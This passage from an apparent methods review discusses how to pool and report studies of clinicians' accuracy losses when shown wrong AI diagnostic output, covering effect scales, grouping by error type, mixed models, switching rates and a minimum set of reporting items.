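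The largest comparison tentatively favours ratios over the risk difference. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) recalculated 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. I² was higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of them and lower in about 10% to 15%. They note that I² is itself uncertain and grows with sample size, and present the result only as supporting evidence.

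The debate has limited relevance to wrong AI output, because patients in drug trials do not choose among two, seven or hundreds of answers. In the three invented studies, the odds ratios are 2.67, 1.28 and 1, so the results still disagree after switching from points to odds, and the average of 1.5 again describes none of the tasks. The better scale depends on how readers use advice, which drug trials cannot show.

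### Grouping, case-level data and reporting

One improvement is to pool only studies with the same answer format, the same kind of AI error and the same kind of comparison. Few studies remain after that. Four of the yes-or-no experiments described earlier compared wrong AI output with unaided reading and allow missed disease to be separated from false alarms:

| Experiment | Loss when the AI missed cancer | Loss when the AI raised a false alarm |
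|---|---|---|
| Alberdi, mammograms | 25 points | |
| Taib, mammograms | 32 points | −18 points (a gain) |
| Bernstein, chest radiographs, result kept, no box | 30 points | 35 points |
| Brain aneurysms, inexperienced readers | | 40 points |

The three experiments found similar losses on missed cancers, and an average of about 29 points would be a fair summary. However, Alberdi and colleagues compared separate groups of readers, and the chest radiologists' threshold moved about twice as far as the others'. The false-alarm results should not be pooled, because they differ on whether wrong output helps or harms.

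Case-level data, meaning every reader's answer to every case, would let a pooled analysis account for correlation between readings of the same image. The 12-point loss in Yi and colleagues' study of ear disease, for example, comes from 65 readings of only five images. If results on the same image have a correlation of 0.3, those readings carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. A pooled analysis that ignored the correlation would give the study far too much weight.

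A mixed model accounts for such repetition by estimating how skilled each reader is and how hard each case is. A simple version for the same readers and cases with and without AI is

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of wrong AI + reader effect + case effect.

Researchers could add terms that let the effect of wrong AI output vary between readers and between studies. Rosbach and colleagues used linear mixed models within a single experiment to estimate how much weight pathologists gave to the AI. Across studies, the version above would still assume that wrong advice changes the odds by the same factor in every format.

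An alternative is to pool how often clinicians switch to the AI's wrong answer, rather than how much accuracy they lose. The formula from the section on chance levels describes a loss using a, the share of known answers that clinicians abandon for the AI's wrong answer, and b, the share of guesses they abandon for it. In all three invented studies, a is 0 and b is 100%, so the studies agree on both shares.

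With seven options, researchers can estimate both shares if they record which wrong answers people switch from and to. Suppose that unaided accuracy is 65.7%, so readers know 60% of the answers and guess the rest, and that wrong AI output lowers their accuracy by 11.7 points. Suppose also that in 28.6 of every 100 cases, readers switch from another wrong answer to the AI's. Without AI, guessers would have picked one of those other wrong answers in 28.6 cases, so b is 100%. Lost correct guesses account for 5.7 points of the loss, and the other 6 points come from the 60 known answers, so a is 10%.

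For tasks with two answer options, researchers would need confidence ratings or a mix of easy and hard cases instead. For free-text tasks, they would have to estimate b from how often readers adopt the AI's wrong answer. All of these estimates depend on how accurate the guessing formula is.

Any of these analyses requires studies to publish more than one percentage. A minimum set of items would be:

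- the number of answer options, and the rules for scoring both the clinician and the AI
- the number of wrong-AI cases, the AI's error rate in the whole test, and whether the errors were planted or natural
- the type of error, meaning misses and false alarms in detection tasks, and the AI's actual wrong answer in other formats
- unaided accuracy on the same wrong-AI cases, and whether it came from an earlier reading, a first answer or another group
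- the number of wrong-AI cases that went from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong, with moves to the AI's answer counted separately
- anonymised answers for each reader and case

Reviewers cannot count on getting these data later. Krakowski and colleagues asked nine research teams for extra data or clarification, and five sent data. For four of the studies in their review, raw data were not available for every experiment or lesion.
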